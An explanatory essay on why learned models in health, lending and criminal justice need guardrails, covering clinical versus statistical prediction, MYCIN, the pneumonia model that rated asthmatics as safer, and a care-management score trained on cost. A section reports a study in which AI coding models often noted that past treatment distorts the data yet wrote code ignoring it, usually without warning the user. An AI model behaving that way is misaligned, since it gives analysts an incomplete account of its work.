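# Why machine learning raised the need for guardrails in health, lending and criminal justice

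## How learned models differ from written rules

Machine learning is a way of building software from past examples instead of written rules. A programmer who wants software to sort loan applications can write out the rules for a good application, or can take several years of old loans, marked with which borrowers repaid, and run a procedure that searches for the pattern that best separates the two groups. The program that results from this search is called a learned model. Some learned models are very large neural networks. Others, including several of the best-known models in medicine and criminal justice, are short statistical formulas that add up a dozen weighted facts about a person.

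A use of a model is high-risk if an error can harm someone's health or deprive them of liberty, income or access to credit. A guardrail is any technical, organisational or legal check meant to prevent or limit harm from a model's errors. For example, a hospital might test a model on its own patients before putting it into use, or an agency might require human review, in which a person must check a model's output before it takes effect. Laws can also be guardrails, such as those against disparate impact, which occurs when a neutral-looking practice falls harder on a protected group, whatever the intent. *Five AI Fails (And How We Can Learn From Them)* (2021), from MITRE, an American non-profit that does research for the government, adds simpler guardrails, such as a cap on how extreme an output can be or a pen-and-paper backup.

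In discussions of chatbots, "guardrails" has a narrower meaning: filters that block certain requests, and extra training that makes a chatbot refuse them. *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), a report from the US National Academies, which advise the American government on science, describes both, along with "jailbreaking", the tricks people use to get round them. Content filters would not help a patient whose risk score is too low, because the wrong score looks like an ordinary number.

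### Why people wanted statistical prediction

The appeal of statistical prediction predates most of the software now used for it. In 1954 Paul Meehl, a psychologist at the University of Minnesota, published *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*. The book compared forecasts by experienced professionals, who weighed the facts and formed a judgement, with those a clerk could produce by putting the same facts into a formula. Meehl reviewed about 20 studies, on questions such as whether a prisoner would stay out of trouble on parole, and found almost no evidence that the professionals predicted better. The sociologist Ernest Burgess had done similar statistical work on parole in 1928, using the records of 3,000 Illinois parolees.

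Later research has mostly supported Meehl. *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) pooled studies of human health and behaviour and found that formulas were about 10% more accurate than professionals on average. Depending on the analysis, the formula did substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies and the professional in 6% to 16%. The two were roughly level in the rest. The professionals' experience made no difference to this pattern, but they did worse relative to the formulas when they had access to an interview with the person.

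Most of the formulas in this literature were simple weighted sums, so the finding does not depend on neural networks. It applies to questions with a few possible answers and facts already in machine-readable form, and it compares both sides on their average performance over many cases. A formula can do better on average and still be badly wrong about some identifiable group of people. Some outcomes are also hard to predict by any method. Scimex's *AI tools fall short in predicting suicide, study finds* (2025) reported that Matthew Spittal of the University of Melbourne and colleagues analysed 53 studies and concluded that machine learning predicted suicidal behaviour too poorly for screening or for choosing whom to treat first.

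### Rules that a doctor could dispute

In the early 1970s, a group at Stanford University began work on MYCIN, an "expert system", a program that holds a specialist's knowledge as a large set of written rules. It was designed to advise doctors on which antibiotics to give a patient with an infection. According to the project's history, *The Context of the MYCIN Experiments*, the group first considered storing medical facts as a network of linked concepts. They settled on if-then rules partly because the two physicians who supplied the knowledge, Stanley Cohen and Stanton Axline, found them easier to "understand and critique". Edward Shortliffe, the medical student who wrote the early program, could quickly show them what followed from the rules they had stated at each meeting.

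*Methods for Generating Explanations*, by Scott, Clancey and colleagues, prints one of these rules in full. Under Rule 9, if an organism is gram-negative (it does not hold a certain laboratory stain) and round, there is strongly suggestive evidence, at a strength of 0.8, that it is *Neisseria*, the genus of bacteria that causes one form of meningitis. The 0.8 is how firmly to believe the conclusion if both conditions definitely hold.

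A doctor could also question the program during a consultation. When the screen showed a question about whether the patient had caught the infection in hospital, the doctor could type WHY, and the program would print the rule that needed the answer, showing which conditions were already met and which one was still open. Typing HOW next to any of those conditions brought up the rule behind it, or a reminder that the doctor had supplied the fact a few questions earlier. Someone who thought 0.8 was too high for Rule 9 knew which number to dispute and whom to raise it with.

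MYCIN never went into routine clinical use, but limited evidence suggests it was good at its job. In *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice*, Yu, Fagan and colleagues took ten difficult meningitis cases and collected ten prescriptions for each: MYCIN's, those of seven Stanford physicians and a medical student, and the treatment the patient had actually received. Eight specialists from other institutions graded the prescriptions without knowing that a program had produced any of them. They accepted 65% of MYCIN's, against an average of 55.5% for the five Stanford faculty members and 30% for the student. The best faculty member reached 62.5%, only two ratings out of 80 fewer than MYCIN. The graders also disagreed with one another. In one case, four of them had chosen penicillin, as MYCIN had, while the other four wanted a second drug and marked penicillin alone as unacceptable.

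William Clancey, a member of the MYCIN group, argued in *The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System* that the system's readable rules linked findings to diagnoses but left out the deeper knowledge of disease that justified those links. A doctor might read Rule 9 and still need a textbook to judge it. Written rules can also cause harm, as they have on a large scale at some welfare agencies, but critics can at least point to a specific rule and challenge it.

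For some tasks, nobody can write the rules. No one has produced a usable definition of what a car or a tumour looks like in terms of the brightness of individual pixels. But people can collect thousands of pictures and mark the ones that contain a tumour, and a fitting procedure can use them to produce a model that detects tumours.

### How developers build a learned model

Suppose a hospital wants to predict which patients will fall seriously ill in the month after they go home, so that a nurse can call them.

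Building a learned model begins with choosing a target, the quantity that a decision-maker needs to know. In this example, the target is serious illness within a month. Somebody has to choose to predict illness rather than, say, a patient's need for help with washing and cooking, and to look ahead a month rather than a year, because the data don't determine either choice.

Developers then look for a label, the recorded outcome that they will train the model to predict. The hospital's records have a column for readmissions but none for "fell seriously ill", so they use readmission as a proxy label, which stands in for a target nobody recorded. Cost can also stand in for illness, and arrest for crime. A proxy never matches its target perfectly. For example, a patient who collapses at home and goes to a different hospital will appear in these records as a success.

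Developers next choose the inputs, the facts about each patient that the model will use. Age, diagnoses, test results and earlier visits are obvious candidates. Developers must also decide whether to include postcode, which may improve the predictions but also carries information about race and income. In practice, they tend to use whatever data is available. The National Academies note that many projects do not collect their training data systematically and rely on data gathered for another purpose.

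Human choices shape even fitting, the step that looks most like pure mathematics. The model contains adjustable numbers, perhaps a dozen weights in a simple score and millions or billions in a neural network. A procedure gradually changes them to reduce the "loss", a measure of the total error on the training records. People choose both the type of model and the loss. The usual loss is an average over all the records, and the National Academies point out that this tends to favor accuracy on common cases over accuracy on rare ones. Developers can make some errors count for more than others, but statisticians have no special authority to decide how much worse it is to miss a sick patient than to telephone a healthy one.

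Before fitting the model, the developers set aside part of the records, perhaps a fifth. Afterwards they run the model on these held-out records and compare its predictions with the labels. This catches a model that has only memorised its training data. People must still decide how to divide the records (at random, by date or by hospital) and which measure of success to report.

Finally, the hospital must choose a threshold. The model usually outputs a number, and a nurse calls each patient whose number is above the threshold. With a lower threshold, nurses call more of the patients who will become ill, but also more who will not. A sensible threshold depends on how many nurses there are.

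MITRE concludes from choices like these that no AI application is neutral. That seems right, if it means that a model reflects somebody's priorities whether or not anyone wrote them down. In MYCIN those priorities were in the rules, but in a learned model they are spread across half a dozen decisions, some of which the developers may not have noticed making.

### Measuring the errors

The following numbers are invented. The hospital runs its model on 1,000 patients, of whom 100 later have the outcome.

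| | Outcome occurred | Outcome did not occur | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model flagged the patient | 70 | 180 | 250 |
| Model did not flag the patient | 30 | 720 | 750 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

The base rate, the share of a group in which the predicted outcome occurs, is 100 out of 1,000, or 10%. Three other measures describe the model's performance:

- Sensitivity is the share of people with the outcome whom the model flags: 70 of 100, or 70%.
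- The false positive rate is the share of people without the outcome whom the model wrongly flags: 180 of 900, or 20%.
- Positive predictive value is the share of flagged people who have the outcome: 70 of 250, or 28%.

All three figures describe the same model on the same day. It catches seven in ten of the patients who will become ill, but nearly three-quarters of the calls go to people who would have been fine. Overall accuracy is less useful than either of these measures, because a model that never flagged anyone would be correct for 900 of the 1,000 patients, while this one is correct for 790, or 79%.

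Positive predictive value also depends heavily on the base rate:

positive predictive value = (sensitivity × base rate) ÷ [sensitivity × base rate + false positive rate × (1 − base rate)]

The probability that a flagged patient has the outcome, called the positive predictive value, depends on how common the outcome is, even if the model doesn't change. With a sensitivity of 70% and a false positive rate of 20%, it is 28% when 10% of patients have the outcome. It rises to 60% in a ward where 30% have it and falls to about 7% in a healthier population where 2% do.

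Developers often report the AUC (area under the curve), which does not depend on any threshold. It is the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen person with the outcome above a randomly chosen person without it, and random guessing scores 0.5. The 1,000 patients above form 100 × 900 = 90,000 such pairs. If the model's only output were "flag" or "no flag", it would order 67,500 of them correctly, counting each tie as half, for an AUC of 0.75. The AUC is useful for comparing models, but a hospital cannot use it to predict how many alarms its staff will face, because that depends on the threshold and the base rate.

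### Checking a model that has no written specification

Engineers had an established way of assuring safety-critical software, such as the programs that fly aircraft, well before machine learning. They write a specification for each part, build the part, and check it against the specification. They also check whether the whole system suits its purpose, and in many industries they present their evidence in a document called a safety case. If a specification requires a valve to close above a certain pressure, an inspector can find the code that closes the valve and test it above that pressure.

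With a learned model, the inspector has no such sentence to start from. According to the National Academies, an ordinary component has a written functional specification, while the specification for a learned component is a set of training examples. No data set can hold every possible combination of inputs, so this kind of specification is always incomplete. For inputs the examples don't cover, engineers have to assume that similar cases should get similar answers. An inspector can read every line of the fitting code, find no bugs, and still not know how the model will treat a 90-year-old with two rare diseases.

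A large neural network is too obscure for anyone to spot gaps by reading it. A short score is much easier to check, since anyone can look at its dozen weights. Even then, a weight summarizes what happened in some old records, and there may be no expert like Cohen or Axline who can explain it.

As of the end of 2024, according to a National Academies survey of the field, mathematical proofs about learned models covered only narrow properties and did not scale to large networks. Engineers therefore have to rely on testing, and test results fall far short of engineering standards. The best image-recognition model cited in the survey was right 97.0% of the time on a standard benchmark, whereas a common requirement for safety-critical systems is an error rate of one in a billion. The National Academies committee does not expect better learning methods alone to close the gap, and advises engineers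 to surround the model with other safeguards, such as radar that still works when a camera-based system fails.

That committee considered only physical harm, from things like cars, surgical robots and power grids, and excluded fairness and finance. Its point about data acting as the specification applies equally to lending and criminal justice. The remedies are harder to apply there, since a bank, for example, has no instrument like radar to show whether an applicant it turned down would have repaid.

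The held-out test is therefore important, but it shows only how well a model handles cases like those in the data. Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model learned from and the data it is used on. The National Academies give the example of a medical imaging system trained at a university hospital and then installed in a hospital that serves military veterans or rural patients. Cases that were rare at the first hospital may be common at the second, so the system makes more errors. A change of equipment alone can cause errors, since models trained on scans from one make of MRI scanner have lost accuracy on scans from another. The usual guardrail is external validation, which means testing a model on people and places whose data were not used to build it.

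A learned model can also become less accurate over time. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, describes a model that Google built in 2008 to predict flu outbreaks from people's search queries. It was accurate at first, but by 2013 it was predicting twice as much flu as there was, and Google dropped it in 2015 after several attempts to repair it. Google has released few details, but part of the problem appears to be that people's search habits had changed, partly because Google had changed its own product. Regular retraining on new records can help, but it risks creating a feedback loop, in which a model's outputs shape the data it later learns from.

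A held-out test can miss errors even when nothing has shifted, because the held-out records contain the same flaw as the training records. A model that tells bears from dogs by the snow in the background will pass if snow appears with the same animal in the test photographs. The hospital's readmission model could fail in the same way. Suppose that patients from one district usually go to the hospital across town when they fall ill again. Both the training and held-out records would then show few readmissions among them. The model would rate these patients as safe and get an excellent test score, and the nurses would stop calling them.

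## The pneumonia model that rated asthma patients as safer

In the mid-1990s, researchers based largely in Pittsburgh caught a flaw of this kind before it affected any patients. They wanted to know which people with pneumonia could safely recover at home. Hospital treatment cost 18 to 28 times as much as home treatment, and a hospital stay carries its own risks. The plan was to predict each patient's chance of dying, admit those at high risk and send the others home with antibiotics.

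*An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality* (Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues, 1997) describes the main data set, which covers 14,199 adults treated for pneumonia at 78 American hospitals in 1987 and 1988. About 11% of them died. The team fitted eight kinds of model to data from 9,847 of these patients and tested them on the other 4,352. The models included a neural network and logistic regression, a simple statistical method that adds up weighted facts about a patient and converts the total into a probability.

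A third program learned if-then rules like MYCIN's, but it extracted them from the records instead of getting them from doctors. *The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models* (Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues, 1995) includes a rule that rates any patient with a systolic blood pressure below 60 as high risk.

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) reports that, on one of the project's data sets, the program also learned that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma were less likely to die than other patients. (Rich Caruana had worked on the project as a graduate student.) The rule looked absurd because asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous, but it described the records correctly. The paper explains, without giving figures, that hospitals usually sent asthmatics with pneumonia straight to intensive care, and the care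 worked so well that they died less often than the average patient. The North Carolina Medical Journal, introducing a later interview with Caruana, cites earlier research that suggests another reason, which is that people with asthma tend to seek help sooner.

The neural networks had learned from the same records, so the team assumed that they had picked up the same pattern. The networks were the most accurate models, with an AUC of 0.86 on one data set against 0.77 for logistic regression, but the team judged them too risky to use on patients and chose logistic regression. The team knew several ways to fix the asthma problem in a network, such as retraining it without asthmatics, but worried about similar patterns that nobody had found. For example, pregnant women might also have received prompt care, and the network would then recommend sending them home. Logistic regression had learned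 the asthma pattern too, but anyone could see the weight on asthma and change it from negative to positive.

This caution probably reduced accuracy by less than those two figures suggest. They match results in Cooper, Abraham and colleagues (2005), *Predicting dire outcomes of patients with community acquired pneumonia*, which tested the models on only 686 patients. The models predicted death, severe complications or certain emergency admissions to intensive care. Logistic regression scored 0.828 when the team fitted it to 1,200 patients but 0.774 with 1,601, possibly because of how the team selected variables. The readable rule learner scored 0.851, statistically indistinguishable from the network's 0.863. On the larger data set, Caruana and colleagues put the network's lead over logistic regression at only about 0.02.

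### Why a true pattern was dangerous

Suppose, for example, that a hospital has records of 1,000 asthmatics with pneumonia. It gave 900 of them intensive care, and 45 of those (5%) died. Of the 100 who did not get intensive care, 25 (25%) died. In total, 70 of the 1,000 (7%) died. If 11% of all pneumonia patients died, asthma would appear to lower the risk of death.

Suppose the hospital starts sending home everyone whose predicted risk of death is below 10%. The model predicts a 7% risk for asthmatics, so they go home. If 25% of asthmatics die without intensive care, 250 of the next 1,000 will die instead of 70.

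X stands for the facts known about a patient on arrival, and Y for the recorded outcome, with 1 for death and 0 for survival. Y(0) is the outcome the patient would have without the care in question. E[Y | X] is the average of Y among patients with the same X, which is their death rate. A model fitted to all the records estimates E[Y | X], the death rate under past care, which is 7% for asthmatics. A doctor deciding whether to admit a patient needs E[Y(0) | X], the death rate without that care, which is 25% for asthmatics.

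With T = 1 for patients who got the care and T = 0 for those who did not, the recorded average breaks down like this:

E[Y | X] = P(T = 1 | X) × E[Y | X, T = 1] + P(T = 0 | X) × E[Y | X, T = 0]

7% = 0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 25%

The 7% therefore depends on both the disease and how often doctors used intensive care. If they had used it for half the asthmatics, the records would show 15%. Zhang and Coston (2026), in *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?*, call this problem "decision dependency".

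The model predicted death, which was exactly what the doctors wanted to prevent, so it did not have a proxy label, as a model that predicts cost in place of illness does. More data would only have made the 7% estimate more precise. The error would have improved the model's score on a held-out test, because the asthmatics in that test had also been through intensive care.

In 1997, Cooper and colleagues acknowledged that they were assuming a patient with a very low chance of dying in hospital would also have a very low chance of dying at home. Asthma patients are a counterexample. The cleanest test would have been to send patients home at random, but the researchers rejected this as unethical because some of the sicker patients would have done better in hospital.

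The same assumption supported a financial estimate in 2005. Cooper and colleagues calculated that their neural network would have sent home 394 of the 686 test patients, while the doctors had sent home 280. Only 1.3% of the network's group had a bad outcome, against 1.8% of the doctors' group, and the researchers estimated that using the network could save about $1.5 billion a year across the United States. However, 132 of the 394 patients, a third of the network's group, had in fact been in hospital. The researchers assumed that these patients would have done just as well at home, though they acknowledged this and called their results preliminary.

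### Training only on untreated patients

The standard repair is to fit the model only to people who did not receive the treatment. In the invented example, developers would discard the 900 asthmatics who had intensive care and learn from the other 100, which gives the right answer of 25%. Zhang and Coston set out the reasoning in two steps:

E[Y(0) | X] = E[Y(0) | X, T = 0] = E[Y | X, T = 0]

The step on the right is true almost by definition, since an untreated person's recorded outcome is their outcome without treatment. The step on the left assumes conditional ignorability, which means that among patients with the same recorded facts, those who were treated would have been no more likely to die without treatment than those who weren't. The method also needs overlap, meaning that every kind of patient the model will assess must include some who went untreated.

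Ignorability is hard to believe in a hospital, because doctors notice things that never enter the records, such as a patient gasping too hard to finish a sentence. Suppose the 100 asthmatics outside intensive care were there because they looked relatively well, and 40% of the other 900 would have died without intensive care. The true death rate for all asthmatics without intensive care would be 0.9 × 40% + 0.1 × 25% = 38.5%, but the repaired model would still predict 25%. Nobody can calculate the size of this error from the data, because nobody observed what would have happened to the 900 without intensive care.

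Overlap fails when almost everyone in a group got the treatment. If the hospital had put 995 of its 1,000 asthmatics in intensive care, the model would have only five people from whom to learn the risk without it. In the North Carolina Medical Journal interview, Caruana gives the example of a hospital that gives a daily baby aspirin to every patient with certain heart conditions. Its records can never show those patients' risk without aspirin. A model will still output a number for them, extrapolated from people who differ from them. Courts similarly cannot observe whether a defendant they jailed would have come back for trial.

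The repair was impossible with the original pneumonia data because all 14,199 patients had been admitted to hospital. If the treatment is admission, the records contain no untreated patients. Ambrosino and colleagues recognised this in 1995 and relabelled their predictions as low or high risk of dying *in hospital*. The project's later data set did include people treated at home, but only five of the 280 in its test set had a bad outcome, which is very little to learn from.

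Another option is to test the tool's effect on patients. In 1997, Cooper and colleagues suggested a trial in which randomly chosen doctors would see a model's predictions and others would not. This is ethical because doctors still make the decisions. Their 2005 paper cites a broadly similar controlled trial with 1,743 pneumonia patients, in which access to a model's predictions reduced the use of hospital resources without harming patients' well-being. A trial measures what happens to patients regardless of what the model has learned, but it could miss harm to a small group such as asthmatics if the average patient did well.

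### A model that doctors can read and edit

Caruana and colleagues proposed a different guardrail in 2015: a model accurate enough to compete with opaque ones, but simple enough for a doctor to find a bad pattern and remove it. They used a generalized additive model, or GAM:

g(E[y]) = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₚ(xₚ)

Here y is the outcome, β₀ is a baseline and each x is one fact about the patient, such as age or temperature. Each f is a curve that converts that fact into points of risk. The function g puts the total on the log odds scale, and a short formula converts it back into a probability. Logistic regression is the special case in which every curve is a straight line. The curves in a GAM can bend, so risk can, for example, stay flat until age 50 and then climb.

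Because the model only adds, a doctor can look at each curve separately. Take a baseline risk of 10%, or −2.2 points. In the pneumonia model, being 86 years old adds about 0.35 and a fever above 41.5°C adds about 1. The total of −0.85 corresponds to a risk of about 30%. The authors also built a version called GA2M, which adds terms for a few pairs of facts:

g(E[y]) = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

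A heat map can display each pair of variables. The one for age and cancer shows that cancer raises the risk most in the youngest patients.

On the same 14,199 patients, split into training and test records as in the 1990s, GA2M had an AUC of 0.857, the plain GAM 0.854 and logistic regression 0.843. Random forests and LogitBoost, two opaque methods that combine many decision trees, scored 0.846 and 0.849. These differences are small. Out of 1,000 pairs of one patient who died and one who survived, GA2M would put about 14 more in the right order than logistic regression. But on this problem, at least, the readable model was no less accurate than the two opaque ones tested.

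Like its predecessors, GA2M learned to associate asthma with lower risk, but it showed the pattern as a single graph, which an expert could delete or redraw so that asthma raises the risk. The authors centre each graph on zero, so deleting one does not shift the model's average prediction. They also found that chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain appeared to lower the risk of death. They suspect that earlier or more aggressive care explains these patterns too, and say that researchers on the 1990s project had not recognised either one.

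Deleting the asthma term makes the model rate an asthmatic as safe as an otherwise identical patient without asthma, which is still wrong if asthmatics are at much higher risk. Redrawing the term requires a number that the data can't provide, so an expert has to estimate it, much as Cohen and Axline did for MYCIN. The edited model would also tend to score worse on the held-out records, because asthmatics in those records did die less often. A hospital that chose the model with the highest AUC would therefore tend to choose the dangerous version.

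### The dispute over readable models

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin made the best-known general case for readable models in a 2019 paper, which argued that people making high-stakes decisions should use models that are understandable from the start instead of trying to explain opaque ones afterwards. Such explanations come from a separate method that approximates the opaque model, and the approximation can be wrong. A GAM's graphs, by contrast, are the model itself. Rudin also denies that making a model readable generally reduces its accuracy. *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (2026), which discusses the argument, notes that building a readable model as accurate as an opaque one can take considerable expert work.

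Some recent comparisons do find that readable models are less accurate. *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026) reports an AUC of 0.917 for an opaque model and 0.900 for a GAM, and argues that an opaque model with good explanations shows nearly as much as the GAM would. *An interpretable data-driven approach to optimizing clinical fall risk assessment* (2025) compares a readable model of hospital falls with XGBoost, a popular program that combines many decision trees. XGBoost did better, but the readable model still improved substantially on the checklist already in use. A hospital that uses the checklist may find the readable model easier to adopt.

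The loss of accuracy can also be uneven across cases. *When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?* (2026) tests readable rules for allocating donated kidneys. The rules were essentially as accurate as XGBoost in the more clear-cut cases, and most of their extra error came from an identifiable group of harder cases. The system uses XGBoost for kidneys that its rules cannot resolve. *Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare* (2026) recommends readable models as the first choice for high-stakes clinical work, but warns that they are weakest where many facts interact in complicated ways. *Machine Learning for Medicine Must Be Interpretable, Shareable, Reproducible and Accountable* (2025) concedes that simple scores may be too inaccurate for complex data. Genetic data is one obvious example, and medical images are another, because a GAM with one curve per pixel would be useless.

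Simple models may hold up better when conditions change. In *Epistemic Compression*, Lukas (2026) fitted a neural network and a logistic regression to records of 68,546 intensive-care stays. The network's AUC fell from 0.954 on its training data to 0.760 on later patients, while logistic regression's went from 0.733 to 0.739. Lukas's reading of this as a win for simplicity is generous, because scores on training data reward memorisation and the network would still have ranked a hospital's patients better throughout. The network's worst AUC in any period was 0.740, compared with 0.716 for logistic regression.

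AUC is a problematic way to settle this argument because it measures how well a model predicts the recorded outcomes. If past treatment shaped those outcomes, part of an opaque model's lead may come from learning more thoroughly who got good care. Learning the asthma pattern would have raised its score. Where treatment had little effect on the outcome, a lead of 0.017 is a real advantage and may be worth having. A hospital can't tell from the score alone which situation it is in.

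The more serious objection to readable models is that people may still overlook problems in them. The 1990s team had readable models and still missed the patterns involving chronic lung disease and chest pain. Asthma stood out because every doctor knows that it is bad for the lungs. Other patterns are harder to judge. The 2015 pneumonia model shows a jump in risk at about age 86, and Caruana and colleagues could not say whether doctors treat the very old differently or the jump is an accident of the data. Their second model, which predicts hospital readmissions, has more than 4,000 terms. The paper shows the six most important ones for each of three patients, which explains those predictions reasonably well but is a poor way to find dangerous terms that affect other patients.

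Caruana told the North Carolina Medical Journal that every model trained on medical data has learned "a half a dozen things which are wrong" for its intended use. He also said that many users of a finished model never want to look inside it and would rather see a red, yellow or green light. If so, readability protects patients only when somebody with medical knowledge goes through the model before the hospital starts using it. That person then has a chance to catch the error, which they would not have with a large neural network.

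### When AI models write the predictor

Analysts increasingly ask AI models to write this kind of software for them. Zhang and Coston tested whether 11 models from OpenAI and Anthropic would detect that past decisions had shaped the outcomes. Each model received a task description, an explanation of the data and ten sample rows, and had to write code for a predictor. The tasks came from health care, child welfare and job training. Another AI model graded the code, which the researchers did not run. For the newest models' code, its grades matched a human author's in 104 of 105 sampled cases.

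In the health care task, the predictor would help choose patients for a programme of extra care. The programme might lower a patient's later costs, so the right target was the expected cost without it. Cost is also a poor measure of illness, but the study set that problem aside. Without a hint, none of the 180 responses from the six older models accounted for the programme's effect on costs. Among the five newest models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, 3 of 150 responses did, or 2%. The newest models did better on the child welfare task, at 23%, and the job-training task, at 78%. The authors suspect the job-training data helped because it is famous in research on cause and effect, so the models may have seen discussions of it.

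The low health care figure needs context, because only about 0.9% of the patients in that data set had joined the programme, whereas nearly all of the asthmatic pneumonia patients had received the treatment. Training on everyone in the health care data would therefore probably have changed most predictions very little. Still, the responses did not usually reflect a considered choice to ignore the problem. In 60 of the 150 health care responses, the newest models mentioned the problem but wrote code that did nothing about it, and only 25 of those 60 responses warned that the code did not estimate outcomes without the programme.

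Instructions made a large difference. When the prompt stated the target, the ignorability assumption and the method, 99% to 100% of responses from both older and newer models used a correct procedure. For the newest models, a plain description of how the predictions would be used and how the decision might affect outcomes was enough in 1,345 of 1,350 responses. But an analyst has to know about the problem to write that description, and those who don't may accept what the model gives them. Zhang and Coston cite an Anthropic study in which 92% of expert analysts chose the outcome measure that their AI agent had been randomly told to favour.

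Correct code also leaves the assumptions unchecked. When the researchers told the newest models to train only on untreated patients and explained why treated patients' outcomes would mislead, all 150 health care responses used a correct procedure, but only 17 named any assumption behind it. If a hospital sends nearly every asthmatic to intensive care, an analyst there could get flawless code this way, fit a model to the few asthmatics who weren't sent, and never learn that there were too few of them.

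## The care-management score that predicted cost instead of illness

Much commercial software in American health care predicts cost, as in Zhang and Coston's health care task. Hospitals and insurers run "high-risk care management" programmes, which give patients with complicated illnesses extra help, such as a dedicated nurse and more appointments with their doctor. The programmes are expensive, so their operators use risk scores to choose patients. By industry estimates, such scores cover about 200 million people in the United States each year.

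*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one of the most widely used scores at a large academic hospital. The hospital automatically identified patients above the 97th percentile for its programme and referred those above the 55th to their own doctors, who saw some background information and considered whether each patient would benefit.

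The hospital wanted to know which patients would gain most from extra help, which is a question about cause and effect. Health systems usually simplify it by assuming that the patients with the greatest health needs will gain most, so they try to predict need instead. Nobody records need, so the developer trained the model on a proxy label, each patient's total medical spending in the following year.

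Predicting cost seemed reasonable because sicker people generally cost more to treat and the programmes exist partly to save money. Ziad Obermeyer, a health policy researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, says in Scientific American's *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm* (2019) that cost is "a very efficient way to summarize" a person's needs, and that it is available in many data sets and needs no cleaning. When the Society of Actuaries compared ten of the most widely used scores, it judged them by how accurately they predicted cost.

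Spending measures the care that people received, which may be less than they needed. Every patient in the study had insurance, but insured people can still lack transport, child care or time off work. These obstacles are more common among poorer patients, and Black Americans are more likely to be poor. Doctors may also treat Black patients differently, and many Black patients have less trust in doctors. Obermeyer and colleagues cite a trial that randomly assigned Black patients to Black or White doctors. Patients took up more of the recommended preventive care if their doctor was Black. As a result, spending can differ greatly between two equally ill people, and a model trained on spending will rate the one who got less care as healthier.

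### Equal scores, unequal illness

The researchers had records from 2013 to 2015 for 6,079 patients who identified as Black and 43,539 who identified as White. The developer's model calculated each score from the previous year's insurance claims. The researchers compared the score with the patient's spending and health in the year it was supposed to predict. They measured health from diagnoses, blood pressure readings and laboratory tests in the hospital's records. The programme could have distorted this comparison by making its members healthier, as intensive care did for the asthmatics with pneumonia, but several checks ruled out a large effect.

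At the 97th percentile of the score, Black patients had 26.3% more active chronic conditions than White patients, an average of 4.8 compared with 3.8. Black patients also had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia than White patients with the same score. Based on earlier research, the difference in blood sugar alone would imply a 30% difference in death rates.

Differences in spending explain the gap. Among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, the health system spent $1,801 less per year on Black patients than on white patients. Matching patients on their specific conditions reduced the difference to $1,144. Black patients had lower costs for surgery and specialists but higher costs for emergency visits and dialysis, which people often need after earlier treatment has failed or never happened.

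Comparing only average costs and scores would not have revealed the problem, because both were higher for Black patients than for White patients. Black patients' care cost more ($8,442 a year against $7,540), and their average score was slightly higher (the 52nd percentile against the 50th). But they also had more chronic conditions on average (1.90 against 1.20), so a score that measured illness would have ranked them higher still.

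Obermeyer and colleagues estimated that correcting the disparity would raise the Black share of patients automatically identified for extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%. The second figure comes from a simulation that replaced healthier White patients above the 97th percentile of the score with sicker Black patients below it, until Black and White patients at the threshold were equally ill. The simulation used the illnesses that patients turned out to have, information no model would have in advance. It also did not bring in sick White patients from below the threshold. The 46.5% therefore shows how large the disparity was, and a hospital should not expect a better model to reach it.

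### Why the usual checks passed

One standard check is calibration, which asks whether people with the same score go on to have the same average outcome, whatever group they belong to. Let R be the score, C the patient's cost and H the number of chronic conditions. The developer's model did well on cost:

E[C | R, Black] ≈ E[C | R, White]

At the median score, Black patients cost $5,147 and White patients $4,995. In the top 5% of scores, the figures were $35,541 and $34,059. The same check fails if it uses illness instead:

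E[H | R, Black] > E[H | R, White]

A model can predict cost accurately and still misjudge illness. Suppose a health system spends $2,500 a year per chronic condition on patients in group A and $2,000 on those in group B. A patient in group A with four conditions and one in group B with five each cost $10,000 a year. A model that predicts cost perfectly gives them the same score, although the patient in group B is sicker. Improving the cost predictions can't fix this, because they are already perfect.

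A held-out test measures accuracy against the label, so reproducing an error in the label raises the model's score. External validation would not reveal such an error either, unless the new hospital spent its money differently or the testers measured something other than cost.

The developer had also left race out of the inputs, but this did not help because the inputs included detailed past costs, procedures and medications, which already reflected the lower spending on Black patients. Lenders have found that other facts can stand in for race too. Leaving race out of the records altogether would have made things worse, because nobody could have compared Black and white patients.

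Doctors had a chance to correct the score, but they made little difference. Of the patients who joined the programme, 19.2% were Black. Picking patients at random from those with the same scores would have made the Black share 18.3%, while picking those with the most predicted chronic conditions at each score level would have made it 26.9%. Doctors did not fully control enrolment, which also depended on administrative matters such as which practice a patient attended.

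### Training on a different label

The researchers then trained three new models by the same method, each to predict a different label and all without race as an input. "Avoidable costs" are those from emergency visits and hospital stays. The table describes the patients each model placed at or above the 97th percentile in records held out from training.

| Label | Share of all costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions | Black share of group |
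|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Each model did best on the outcome it was trained to predict, and none did terribly on the others. The Black share of the highest-risk group varied much more, nearly doubling from the first row to the last. The avoidable-cost model should interest a hospital that cares mainly about money, because the costs that care management can save are mostly avoidable ones. Care management works mostly by preventing medical crises, and it increases some other spending, such as on primary care. Predicting avoidable costs instead of total costs would also have given Black patients about 50% more places.

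After their analysis, the researchers contacted the developer, which they did not name. The developer repeated their work on 3,695,943 commercially insured patients across the country and found the same problem. By one measure, Black patients in that data had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. The researchers and the developer then kept the inputs and the training process but replaced the label with an index that combined health and cost. This reduced the excess by 84%, to 7,758 conditions.

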